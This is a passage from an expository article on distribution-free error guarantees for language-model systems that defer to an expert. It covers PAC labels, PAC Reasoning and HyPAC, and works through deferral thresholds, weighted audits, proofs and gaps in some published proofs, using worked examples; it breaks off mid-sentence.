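# Distribution-free error guarantees for language models that defer to an expert

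## What is promised when a model may call an expert

The cost of an answer varies widely between language models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, often thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for), while an ordinary chat model answers straight away. The extra steps can be worth their cost on hard mathematics but mostly aren't on easy questions, so it makes sense to try the cheap model first and call the expensive one only when the cheap answer looks doubtful. A person can also fill the expensive role. For example, a company may let a language model label its documents and keep a human annotator for the difficult ones.

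A model that can defer to an expert will sometimes keep its own answer when the expert's would have been better. A family of statistical methods developed since 2021 can limit the resulting harm. These methods use a few hundred example questions to choose the cutoff for deferring, and they come with a proof that the average harm stays below a limit set by the user, at a confidence level the user also sets, whatever the distribution of the questions. Developers who choose the cutoff by intuition, or adjust it until the results on some test questions look acceptable, can't give users a limit they can rely on.

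### The deferral rule

For example, in *PAC Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the *fast model* is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that answers without extended reasoning. The *expert* is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model of the same size that reasons at length before answering. Both work on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. *PAC Reasoning* splits the problems at random into 300 for calibration and 200 for testing, and repeats the whole experiment 100 times.

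Every question goes to the fast model first. Its answer receives an *uncertainty score* U(x), a number from 0 to 1 that should be higher when the answer deserves less trust. A *threshold* u then decides:

$$\text{keep the fast answer if } U(x) < u, \qquad \text{call the expert if } U(x) \ge u.$$

A higher threshold keeps more fast answers. The *calibration set*, here the 300 problems, is used only to choose u. Because it pairs fast answers with expert answers, it shows how much error each possible threshold would have produced on those problems.

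The score can come from inside the model. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *PAC Reasoning* averages the probabilities of the tokens that the fast model actually wrote and subtracts the average from one:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} p_j,$$

where l is the length of the answer and p_j the probability of its j-th token. This is a blunt instrument. In an answer of 400 tokens, 399 of them at probability 0.99, a single doubtful digit at 0.2 moves the score only from 0.010 to 0.012.

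If a provider hides the token probabilities, the developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In *PAC Reasoning*, the researchers show the fast model the question and the proposed answer and ask for a probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. They ask ten times, average the replies and subtract the average from one to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

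The confidence that small models state in words is a weak signal of whether they are right. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets, regardless of its accuracy. Shen also measured how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model answered 89 percent of the science questions correctly but scored only 0.51. Shen proves that rescaling the confidences with any strictly increasing function doesn't change the available trade-offs between answers kept and errors made, because a threshold rule depends only on how the score ranks the questions.

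### The guarantee

The methods limit the *expert-relative loss*, which is what the user loses by getting the fast answer instead of the expert's. In the mathematics example, this loss is 1 when the expert is right and the fast answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. When the expert answers, the loss is 0 by definition. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so *PAC Reasoning* uses the distance in meaning between the two texts as the loss.

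The *population risk* R(u) is the expected loss on a new question under threshold u:

$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\text{expert's answer},\ \text{fast answer})\cdot \mathbf{1}\{U(x) < u\}\,\big].$$

The indicator 1{U(x) < u} equals one for kept answers and zero for the rest, so questions that go to the expert count in the average, but with no loss. The user picks a *tolerance* ε and a *confidence level* 1−α. The procedure returns a threshold û for which

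$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat u) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

For MATH-500, ε is set to 0.03 and α to 0.05. The goal is 95 percent confidence that the system will lose, on average, at most three correct expert answers per hundred questions.

The formula involves two kinds of chance. The expectation inside R is over new questions, while the outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set and any random sampling used in the calculation. After calibration, û and R(û) are both fixed, but nobody can see whether R(û) is below 0.03. The 95 percent describes the procedure. If a thousand teams each drew their own 300 problems and calibrated on them, we would expect at least 950 to get a safe threshold. Any remaining team would have a threshold that is too lax, and further use would not average the error away. Conformal prediction, the best-known relative of these methods, has a different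 kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that its basic form averages over the calibration data and the new case together.

### Why a safe threshold always exists

Suppose ten questions stand in order of rising uncertainty, and the fast model loses to the expert on the fourth and the ninth. A threshold that keeps the first three answers costs nothing. Keeping four costs one loss in ten, keeping eight still costs one in ten, and keeping all ten costs two in ten. Raising the threshold can only add kept answers, each with a loss of zero or more, and the divisor stays at ten. In general, for u ≤ v,

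$$R(v) - R(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\cdot\mathbf{1}\{u \le U(x) < v\}\,\big] \ge 0.$$

This holds for any score, good or bad. It would fail if the divisor were the number of kept answers. In the example, the error rate among kept answers falls from one in four to one in eight as the threshold rises, which is one reason guarantees about kept answers need separate treatment.

If the threshold is zero, no score lies below it, so every question goes to the expert and the risk is zero. A system can therefore meet the promise trivially by asking the expert about everything, as Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025). Calibration in *PAC Reasoning* starts from this point. It raises the threshold one candidate at a time, computes an upper confidence bound on the risk for each (a number that exceeds the true risk with probability at least 1−α), and stops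 as soon as the bound passes ε. If even the lowest candidate fails, the system sends everything to the expert.

The guarantee alone doesn't show that a system is useful. A system that always defers to the expert satisfies it, but runs both models on every question. Among systems that meet the guarantee, the better ones avoid more expert calls. The tolerance ε also has a sensible upper limit, because no expert is needed once ε exceeds the loss from using the fast model for every question.

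### What "distribution-free" covers

The methods here assume no particular shape for the data, whereas textbook error bars often assume one, such as a bell curve. The questions may be mostly easy with a few very hard ones, the fast model may be bad, and the score may be meaningless. Angelopoulos and Bates ask how a guarantee can hold with an arbitrarily bad measure of uncertainty, and answer that in conformal prediction a bad score makes the results less useful but doesn't affect their validity.

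*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an online method called B-PAC, also uses two extreme scores to show that the number of questions sent to the expert under the same error guarantee can depend heavily on the score used to decide when to defer. Suppose a fast model disagrees with the expert on 20 percent of questions, and the tolerance is 5 percent. If the score is 0 whenever the models agree and 1 whenever they disagree, a threshold between the two keeps 80 percent of the fast model's answers with no loss. If the scores are reversed, any threshold above zero keeps all the disagreements and the risk jumps to 20 percent, so the only safe choice is to send everything to the expert. If the score is pure noise, keeping a random share q of the answers gives a risk of 0.2q, so the tolerance allows the system to keep at most a quarter of them.

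One substantial assumption about the data remains. The calibration questions and the later questions must be independent draws from the same source (independent and identically distributed, or *i.i.d.*). *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) states that only the calibration data and the test data need to share a distribution, so the models' training data may come from anywhere. *PAC Reasoning* adds that the two models, the score, the loss and the list of candidate thresholds must all be fixed before calibration begins, so a provider who updates the fast model may have to calibrate again.

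A random split of one benchmark meets the i.i.d. condition more or less by construction. A live service may not meet it, because users ask follow-up questions and next month's problems may be harder than this month's. The theorem no longer applies under such a *distribution shift*, though the system may still behave well.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The formula bounds only the average loss over all questions, so a fast answer with a very low uncertainty score can still be wrong, and the user who receives it gets no warning. The losses may also all fall on one kind of question, such as geometry problems. Because the average includes questions sent to the expert, the loss rate among the kept answers can be much higher than ε. If the system keeps only a tenth of the fast answers, a tolerance of 0.03 permits losses on three in ten of those it keeps.

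Nor does the guarantee cover the expert's own mistakes. Yu and colleagues set out the relation in an appendix:

$$\text{error against the truth} \;\le\; \text{expert-relative loss} + \text{the expert's own error}.$$

In the mathematics example, whenever the system gives a wrong answer, either the expert would have been right, and the case counts towards the expert-relative loss, or the expert would also have been wrong, and it counts towards the expert's error. So if the expert-relative loss is at most ε and the expert errs on at most a share δ of questions, the system errs on at most ε + δ. This addition fails for some losses, such as the distance in meaning that *PAC Reasoning* uses for open-ended text. That distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two numerical summaries, so two turns of 45 degrees each give a loss of about 0.29, but the combined turn of 90 degrees gives a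 loss of 1, which is more than their sum.

The expert's own errors can far exceed the loss that the guarantee controls. *PAC Reasoning* reports both the loss relative to the expert and the system's total error for ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. With a tolerance of 0.009, the mean loss was 0.6 percent, within the limit, but the system got 11.3 percent of the puzzles wrong. The difference of 10.7 points must come from puzzles that the reasoning model also gets wrong. With a much looser tolerance of 0.105, the loss was 8.3 percent and the error 16.8 percent, a difference of 8.5 points. The system now kept about nine in ten of the fast answers, and some of those were right where the reasoning model was wrong. Such cases do not reduce the expert-relative loss, which is why the relation above is an inequality.

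Yu and colleagues give two reasons for measuring against a fallible expert. They argue that deferral is meant to save money without degrading a model that the user has already decided to trust, and that improving that model is a separate task. They also argue that a running system can pay for the expert's answer, whereas the truth is often unavailable at any reasonable price. This second, practical reason seems stronger, but it doesn't fit the MATH-500 example, where the loss counts only cases in which the expert is right. Computing that loss requires an answer key for the calibration problems, and anyone who has the key can also estimate the expert's error on the same problems and report both figures.

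When the expert is a human annotator, the distinction between the expert's label and the correct one is often overlooked. Candès and colleagues define a labelling error as a label that differs from the expert's, so an annotator's mistake counts as correct.

### Where the promise comes from

The idea of being right about most future cases, with high confidence over the data used for fitting, goes back to the *tolerance regions* of the 1940s. A typical region would contain 90 percent of future observations with 99 percent probability. In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the idea from coverage to other losses. Their systems return sets of possible answers. A classifier of brain scans, for example, might return every diagnosis it cannot safely exclude, with a much larger loss for leaving out a stroke than for leaving out "normal". Their definition of a risk-controlling prediction set is the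 formula above in different symbols. They write α for the tolerance and δ for the permitted chance of failure, where the work on deferral writes ε and α.

Deferral closely fits this framework. Lowering the threshold can only lower the loss, just as enlarging the set of diagnoses can. Bates and colleagues also require that some setting bring the risk down to zero, which the expert makes possible in deferral. Because the risk moves in only one direction as the setting changes, a bound that is valid for each setting separately is enough to justify the setting finally chosen, with no correction for having examined many.

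*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a risk that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the tolerance, and accepts the setting only if the calibration data provide enough evidence to reject it. Testing many settings normally requires a stricter standard for each. One way to avoid this is *fixed-sequence testing*, in which the analyst chooses the order beforehand, usually starting with the most promising setting, and stops at the first failure. *PAC Reasoning* uses this search, and its risk also moves in one direction.

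The testing view also handles systems with several parameters and several guarantees. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) applies it to small on-device agents that can defer to a model in the cloud. It calibrates the length of the agent's reasoning together with the deferral threshold, and tests both the agent's reward and the share of steps it defers. Because deferral is limited, sending every step to the expert is no longer a safe fallback. When no setting passes both tests, the agent instead uses full reasoning with no deferral, which neither test has certified.

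## Labelling a fixed dataset with a model and human experts: PAC labels

The guarantee is easiest to prove for a fixed dataset, with no future questions to answer. Suppose a research group wants to label each of 10,000 news articles as politically biased or not. Paying human annotators to label them all is expensive. A language model is much cheaper, but it will mislabel an unknown number of articles. The PAC (probably approximately correct) labels of Candès and colleagues combine the two. The model labels the articles it seems sure of, experts label the rest, and with confidence 1−α the average error over the finished dataset is at most ε.

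The 10,000 articles are fixed, and so are each one's model label, uncertainty score and expert label, even if the expert hasn't provided it yet. The only randomness is in which articles the group picks to check against the expert. The procedure therefore works without the i.i.d. assumption, even if all the articles come from one newspaper and half of them are near-copies of each other. The guarantee covers only these 10,000 articles. Extending it to future articles requires the i.i.d. assumption, as in *PAC Reasoning*. For streams whose content changes over time, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) relies on random audits that continue as items arrive.

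### The audit

Let ℓᵢ be the loss from keeping the model's label for item i instead of the expert's, for example 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. If the group keeps the model's labels for all items with scores up to and including u, the error of the finished dataset is

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}.$$

Computing this exactly would take an expert label for every item the model might keep, which is the expense the group wants to avoid. It estimates L(u) with an audit instead:

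1. Draw m items at random with replacement, so that the same item can come up twice.
2. For each draw, toss a coin that lands heads with probability πᵢ, and ask the expert for a label only on heads.
3. On heads, record the loss divided by πᵢ. On tails, record zero.
4. For each candidate threshold u, set the records of items with scores above u to zero, and compute an upper confidence bound on the mean of the m numbers.
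5. Go through the candidates from the lowest score upwards and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds ε. Call it û.

The model labels every item with a score below û, and the expert labels the rest. If no candidate threshold fails, the model labels the whole dataset. Audited items below û can keep the expert labels they received in the audit, which can only lower the error.

The division by πᵢ makes the estimate correct on average. Let I be the item in one draw and ξ the result of the coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The recorded number is

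$$W(u) = \frac{\xi}{\pi_I}\,\ell_I\,\mathbf{1}\{U_I \le u\}.$$

Every item has the same chance 1/n of being drawn, so

$$\mathbb{E}[W(u)] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\left(\pi_i\cdot\frac{\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i\le u\}}{\pi_i} + (1-\pi_i)\cdot 0\right) = L(u).$$

If the expert has a one-in-five chance of checking an item, that item counts five times when it is checked. This weighting allows the probabilities to differ between items, so the group can check more often where it expects mistakes. Every probability must be above zero, because the audit would miss any error in an item that had no chance of being checked.

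Small probabilities make the estimate noisier. The mean square of the recorded number is the average of ℓᵢ²/πᵢ over the items up to u, so halving every πᵢ doubles it. At π = 0.05, each error found adds 20 to the sum. The audit then needs few expert labels per draw, but the upper bound is further from the true error, and the group needs more draws to tighten it.

### Ten items by hand

Of the ten questions in the previous section, the model gets the fourth and the ninth wrong. Keeping four to eight model labels gives an error of 0.1, and keeping nine or ten gives 0.2. This example uses a tolerance of 0.15 and a confidence of only 80 percent, which keeps the numbers small. The best safe choice is to keep eight labels, but the group doesn't know that.

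The audit makes 24 draws, all with π = ½, so it records every error it finds as a 2. Because all nonzero records are equal, the bound depends only on the number of errors found and can be calculated from the binomial distribution. If the true error up to some threshold were 0.13, each draw would expose an error with probability 0.065, and 24 draws would expose none about 20 percent of the time. With a higher error rate, finding none would be even less likely. The bound when the audit finds no errors is therefore 0.13, which is within the tolerance. If it finds one error, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.24, which exceeds the tolerance. A threshold therefore passes only if the audit found no error at or below it.

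Each draw has a 1/10 × ½ = 0.05 chance of exposing the error in item four, so all 24 draws miss it with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. In the other 71 percent of audits, the search stops at item four and the group keeps three model labels, five fewer than it safely could. In 21 percent of audits, the draws miss the error in item four but expose the one in item nine, and the group keeps the ideal eight. In the remaining 8 percent (0.9²⁴), the draws miss both errors and the group keeps all ten labels. The resulting error of 0.2 violates the guarantee, but the 8 percent failure rate is well below the permitted 20 percent.

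An audit of this size makes no sense for ten items, since it would require expert labels for about seven of them on average. But the bounds of 0.13 and 0.24 depend on the number of draws, not the size of the dataset. The same 24 draws would give the same bounds for ten million items, so the audit becomes a smaller share of the total cost as the dataset grows.

### Why separate bounds are enough

The search checks many bounds before choosing a threshold, but the first-failure rule needs no correction for this, as a short proof shows.

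Let u\* be the lowest candidate at which the true error L(u\*) exceeds ε. If no such candidate exists, every choice is safe. Otherwise u\* is unknown but fixed, because it depends only on the dataset and the scores, not on which items the audit picked.

Suppose the search stops at or before u\*, so û ≤ u\*. The group then keeps only labels with scores below u\*, and by the definition of u\* their total error is at most ε. So the promise can fail only if the search goes past u\*. For that to happen, u\* itself must have passed:

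$$\hat L(u^*) \le \varepsilon < L(u^*).$$

Here the upper bound lies below the true error at one threshold that was fixed before the audit. A valid bound does this with probability at most α, so the promise fails with probability at most α. ∎

Bounds at other thresholds may also be wrong, but this doesn't affect the guarantee. In the ten-item example, u\* is the score of item nine, and the guarantee fails only when there is a false pass at that threshold. The proof doesn't use the fact that L(u) rises with the threshold, but it does require the search to go in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. It also requires the model's labels and scores to be final before the audit begins, because adjusting the scores after seeing the audit would make u\* depend on the draws. If the bound holds only approximately, as with bounds based on a bell curve, the guarantee is also approximate.

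The theorem bounds the average error over the finished dataset, including the expert labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the expected error rate among the accepted labels.

### Text, images and proteins

Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on text annotation with language models, image labels from vision models, sentiment scores, and protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, using α = 0.05 and 1,000 repetitions. The expert is a human annotator for text, but for proteins it is a laboratory experiment that determines the structure, with AlphaFold's prediction from the amino acid sequence as the cheap substitute. A predicted structure is rarely just right or wrong, so the loss has to measure its distance from the experimental one. The tolerance is then an average distance, and choosing it takes some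 knowledge of what the structures will be used for.

The savings in expert work depend heavily on the uncertainty score. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of PAC labels that calibrates on one part of a benchmark and labels the rest. The test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the model and the benchmark's own answers in place of a human expert, with ε and α both set to 0.05. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, a score based on token probabilities saved 43.8 percent of the cost of having the expert label everything, with a mean error of 3.9 percent. A score based on the model's stated confidence saved only 1.1 percent, with a mean error of 1.3 percent. Both mean errors were within the tolerance, but the second score left most of the permitted error unused. On MATH-500 the savings were much closer, at 70.9 percent with token probabilities and 66.2 percent with stated confidence.

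These savings depend on an arbitrary price for human labels. Zeng and colleagues measure cost in tokens and count each human label as 32,768 tokens, the maximum length they allow for a model's answer. Annotators aren't paid by the token, so the percentages are useful for comparing methods under the same price but don't forecast an actual budget.

### Better scores and several models

An uncertainty score can be too high for one kind of item and too low for another. Suppose a dataset holds 500 short texts and 500 long ones, and the model gives each an uncertainty of 0.10 but mislabels 2 percent of the short texts and 18 percent of the long ones. The score is calibrated on average, since the model is wrong on 10 percent of all the texts. But because every text has the same score, the group can't use it to choose which texts to send to experts. It can keep either all of the model's labels, with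 an error of 0.10, or none of them, so at a tolerance of 0.05 it must keep none.

*Multicalibration* requires scores to match the error rate within each group of items as well as overall. The method uses a modest number of expert labels to compare the average score with the observed error rate inside each combination of group and score range. Where they differ, it shifts the scores, and it repeats this until all the gaps are small. One pass may not be enough, because groups can overlap and a shift for one can open a gap in another. In the example, the scores move to 0.02 for the short texts and 0.18 for the long ones. The group can now keep all 500 short texts at an error of 10 in 1,000, or 0.01, which leaves plenty of room for the audit's margin.

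Multicalibration avoids the limit that Shen proved for rescaling all the scores with one increasing function, because it shifts different groups by different amounts and so can change the ranking. It helps only if the model's error rate really differs between the groups, and the labels used for it must be separate from those used for the audit.

When several models are available, Candès and colleagues add a *PAC router*, which picks a model for each item before the deferral rule applies. For example, one model might err on 2 percent of English texts and 30 percent of French ones, and another might do the reverse. If the dataset is split evenly between the languages and the tolerance is 0.03, using either model alone leaves half the items to the expert. A router that sends each text to the model that is better in its language lowers the error for the whole dataset to 0.02, and the expert may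 have nothing to label beyond the audit.

The router learns from expert-labelled items which model to use for each item. It doesn't simply pick the model with the lower uncertainty score, because a score of 0.1 from one model may mean something quite different from 0.1 from another. A badly trained router costs money, but the guarantee still holds. Once the router's choices are final, each item has one model label and one score, and the audit works exactly as before.

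### HyPAC: a reasoning model between the cheap model and the human

A reasoning model costs more than a chat model and usually much less than a person, which suggests using it for the questions in between. HyPAC does this with two thresholds on a single score, u₁ ≤ u₂:

$$\text{label}(x) = \begin{cases}\text{fast model's answer} & \text{if } U(x)\le u_1,\\ \text{reasoning model's answer} & \text{if } u_1 < U(x)\le u_2,\\ \text{human's answer} & \text{if } U(x) > u_2.\end{cases}$$

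The method requests the human label for each item in a calibration set with probability 0.9 and weights the losses by 1/0.9. It then computes an upper bound on the error for every pair of thresholds on a grid. Among the pairs whose bound is at most ε, it chooses the one with the lowest cost on the calibration set. Unlike the original PAC labels, it aims to control the expected error on new items from the same distribution.

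Zeng and colleagues compared this with PAC labels that use only one of the two models. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, set ε and α to 0.05, and averaged over 100 repetitions. For the token-probability score, the table gives the share of cost saved, with the mean error in brackets.

| Benchmark | Fast model + human | Reasoning model + human | HyPAC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
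| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 49.0% (4.0%) | 40.7% (4.0%) | 49.4% (4.1%) |
| MATH-500 | 70.9% (3.4%) | 67.2% (3.1%) | 78.5% (4.0%) |
| MATH-L5 (hard mathematics) | 63.0% (3.5%) | 43.5% (3.4%) | 72.6% (4.2%) |
| ZebraLogic | 43.8% (3.9%) | 45.4% (3.6%) | 46.1% (4.5%) |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 62.1% (3.4%) | 75.3% (2.4%) | 86.5% (3.3%) |

The third source adds about 11 points over the better two-source system on HumanEval+, but less than one point each on MMLU-Redux and ZebraLogic. On MMLU-Redux, the reasoning model is right 81.6 percent of the time and the fast model 79.8 percent, so using the reasoning model as the middle source adds little.

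On MATH-500 the reasoning model errs on 4 percent of the problems, so it would meet the tolerance of 5 percent without any human labels. HyPAC still uses human labels because it has to establish this from 300 calibration problems, and with that many, the upper bound for a true error of 4 percent is typically close to 6 percent. The calibration also takes about 270 human labels, which the reported saving of 78.5 percent doesn't include. Including them, the saving over all 500 problems is roughly 36 percent. For a dataset of 50,000 problems the difference would be very small.

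Some margin for chance is necessary, though. Zeng and colleagues also tested a heuristic based on an earlier method, CoAnnotating. The heuristic accepts a pair of thresholds if the average calibration error is at most ε, with no margin. Its test error exceeded the 5 percent target on the three benchmarks they plotted, while HyPAC's stayed below it.

HyPAC's theorem states the usual guarantee for the chosen pair, but the proof has a gap. HyPAC tests pairs from the largest thresholds to the smallest and stops at the first pair that passes, whereas the first-failure rule starts from the safest setting. HyPAC therefore tests many unsafe pairs, and each test is another chance of a false pass.

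With one threshold, the direction often makes no difference, because a bound that rises steadily with the threshold crosses ε only once. With two thresholds, there is no single crossing point. The pairs (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) might all be slightly unsafe, and none is larger than another in both thresholds. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 15 percent. All the bounds come from the same calibration questions, so false passes probably tend to coincide and the true excess over 5 percent may be small, but the proof doesn't establish the stated level. Fixing one path through the grid in advance and stopping at the first failure would repair the proof, but would consider fewer pairs.

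The proof also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of the score. The paper describes its guarantee as holding for any data and any models, but this assumption restricts both. It could easily fail at some score level when the two models' accuracies are as close as they are on MMLU-Redux. A first-failure search along a fixed path wouldn't need this assumption.

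The cost theorem has the same problem, that two pairs of thresholds can't always be ranked. It states that the chosen pair has the lowest expected cost among all pairs that pass, and its proof assumes that higher thresholds always cost less. This is enough when one passing pair is higher than the others in both thresholds. But (0.2, 0.8) sends fewer questions to humans and to the fast model than (0.4, 0.6) does. Which pair is cheaper depends on how many questions fall in each range, and this can only be estimated from the calibration set. With enough calibration data, the chosen pair should be close to the cheapest, which is a weaker result than the theorem claims.

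The savings also depend on having capable models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, which solve 13.2 and 34.8 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles, HyPAC cost 20 percent more than sending every puzzle to a human. Its mean error was still within the tolerance, at 3.6 percent. The cost function in the theorem can't produce such a loss, because it includes only the cost of the source that supplies each label. The experiments must also have included the cost of model answers that the system discarded.

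## Extending the promise to future questions: PAC Reasoning

PAC labels cover a dataset that is complete before the work begins. A company that answers customers' questions must choose a threshold before the questions arrive. *PAC Reasoning* adapts the audit behind PAC labels to this case. The expert is a thinking model, and the audit controls the population risk R(u), the expected loss on a new question.

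Most of the procedure carries over, but the calibration questions are now a random sample from a larger population, which makes it harder to prove anything about the resulting threshold. The first version of the paper appeared in October 2025. The February 2026 version was titled *On the Provable Performance Guarantee of Efficient Reasoning Models*, which is also the title in the ICLR listing. These earlier versions used a rule for choosing the threshold that their proof did not support, and they treated repeated draws from the calibration set as if they were new questions. The version current in November 2026 corrects both errors.

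### Two ways to measure the loss

For problems with an answer key, the researchers use the *binary loss* from the MATH-500 example, which counts the questions that the expert answers correctly but the system gets wrong. The fast model alone has an average loss of 4.35 percent on MATH-500 and 11.63 percent on ZebraLogic. The tolerances are 3 percent and 8 percent, so on both benchmarks the system has to avoid a little under a third of the fast model's loss.

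Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 750 open-ended prompts, has no answer key, so the researchers use the *semantic loss*, which measures the distance in meaning between the two answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and the loss is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. A developer can compute this loss for any question that both models have answered, but it is a poor guide to correctness. Correct solutions that take different routes may be far apart, and long solutions that differ only in the final digit may be close together. A tolerance of 0.05 means five lost answers per hundred under the binary loss, but it can't be converted into a number of lost answers under the semantic loss. Although the theorem doesn't guarantee it, using thresholds calibrated with the semantic loss did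 produce more correct answers on MATH-500 and ZebraLogic than using the fast model alone.

### Choosing the threshold

Before looking at the calibration data, the developer fixes a grid of candidate thresholds u₁ < … < u_K, for example 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, with u₀ = 0 as the expert-only fallback.

Then comes the weighted audit from PAC labels, with m draws from the n calibration questions. In the MATH-500 experiment, n is 300, the coin is fair (π = ½) and m is 600. For each candidate u, let μ̂(u) be the mean of the m records and σ̂(u) their standard deviation. The upper confidence bound is

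$$\hat L(u) = \hat\mu(u) + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(u)}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here z comes from the bell curve and equals 1.645 for 95 percent confidence.

The search then follows the first-failure rule. If the first four bounds are 0.008, 0.019, 0.027 and 0.034 and the tolerance is 0.03, the search stops at the fourth candidate and returns u₃. It skips all higher candidates, even if some of their bounds would pass.

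### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 3.2, requires the developer to fix both models, the score, the loss and the grid before calibration. It then makes three assumptions:

- The calibration questions are independent draws from the distribution of future questions.
- The loss is never negative, has a finite mean, and is zero when the expert answers.
- For each single candidate u on the grid, the bound is valid for the population risk:

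$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(u)\le\hat L(u)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Under these conditions, the threshold û that the search returns has a population risk of at most ε with probability at least 1−α.

The condition on the bounds is *pointwise*, meaning it applies to each candidate separately. The bounds at different candidates may therefore fail on different calibration sets, and the chance that at least one fails may be well above α.

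The proof is the one for PAC labels, except that the population and the grid, instead of the dataset, now determine the lowest candidate with a risk above ε. The search can return an unsafe threshold only if that one candidate passes its test, and by the pointwise condition this has probability at most α. ∎

The argument works only if the lowest unsafe candidate is the same for every calibration set the developer might draw, so the grid has to be fixed. Earlier texts used the calibration questions' uncertainty scores as candidates. Those scores change with each calibration set, and so does the lowest unsafe candidate. A bound that is valid at each fixed threshold may not hold at a threshold that depends on the calibration data.

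A grid of 10,000 candidate thresholds has the same guarantee as a grid of ten, because the number of candidates doesn't appear in the theorem. A fine grid is useful when most scores fall within a narrow range. The developer can also use the scores of other questions to place the candidates, as long as those questions aren't used for calibration.

### Why the search now stops at the first failure

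The earlier texts chose the largest candidate whose bound passes:

$$\hat u = \max\{u : \hat L(u)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If the bound rises with the threshold, every candidate after the first failure also fails, so this gives the same answer as stopping at the first failure.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that never falls as the system keeps more answers. The mean μ̂(u) can only grow, and the margin added to it is the same at every threshold because it depends on the records only through their range. Bates and colleagues require every bound on the safe side of the chosen setting to pass, and they show that with Hoeffding's bound this reduces to comparing the average loss with one fixed number. For MATH-500, however, the Hoeffding bound in *PAC Reasoning* has a margin of 0.11. With a tolerance of 0.03, the system would send everything to the expert even if the audit found no losses.

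The margin of the bell-curve bound depends on the spread of the records, and that spread can shrink as the threshold rises. For example, the expert might check every draw in an audit of four and find a semantic loss of 0.04 each time. As the threshold rises, the system keeps one answer, then two, three and four.

| Answers kept | Mean of the records | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
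| 2 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At the last step all four records are equal, so the estimated spread drops to zero and the bound falls. With a tolerance of 0.042, the first-failure rule keeps two answers, while the older rule keeps all four.

The earlier proof does not cover this case. It relies on the claim that if û is above the lowest unsafe threshold, the bound at that threshold must have passed. This is true when the search stops at the first failure, but the older rule can skip a failure and accept a higher threshold. Each unsafe candidate then adds another chance of a false pass. Suppose a developer calibrates each candidate on a fresh set of questions, and ten candidates have risks just above ε, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Stopping at the first failure keeps the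 chance of accepting an unsafe threshold at or below 5 percent.

The older rule would be safe if all the bounds held at once with probability 1−α. An earlier proof for fixed datasets assumed that pointwise bounds have this property, which they generally don't. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) uses *uniform* bounds, which hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so the user can look at the whole curve of bounds and then pick any threshold for any reason. The simplest way to get uniform bounds is to divide α by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises z from 1.645 to 3.29, which doubles the margin.

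Candès and colleagues already stopped at the first failure in their 2025 paper, and the revised *PAC Reasoning* returns to their rule.

The change of rule probably made little difference to the thresholds in the experiments. The bell-curve bound can fall as the threshold rises only if the mean of the records is very large compared with their spread. With 600 draws and 95 percent confidence, this requires fewer than three of the records to be zero, but a fair coin alone makes about 300 of them zero. The bound therefore rises throughout, and both rules choose the same candidate from the same grid.

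### More draws from the same questions

The correction about repeated draws matters more in practice. A pollster who phones the same 300 voters twenty times will know their views very precisely but learn nothing more about the rest of the country. Similarly, drawing repeatedly from the same 300 calibration problems gives no more information about problems outside that set.

Let the *pool risk* L̄ₙ(u) be the average loss over the n calibration questions themselves. The audit estimates the pool risk, while the guarantee concerns the population risk. The total error therefore has two parts:

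$$\hat\mu(u)-R(u)=\underbrace{\hat\mu(u)-\bar L_n(u)}_{\text{audit error}}+\underbrace{\bar L_n(u)-R(u)}_{\text{calibration-sample error}}.$$

More draws shrink the audit error, but only a larger calibration set can be expected to shrink the calibration-sample error, because that error depends on which questions happened to be in the set.

In the MATH-500 experiment, the two parts are almost equal. At a threshold with a true binary loss of 3 percent, the audit error has a standard deviation of

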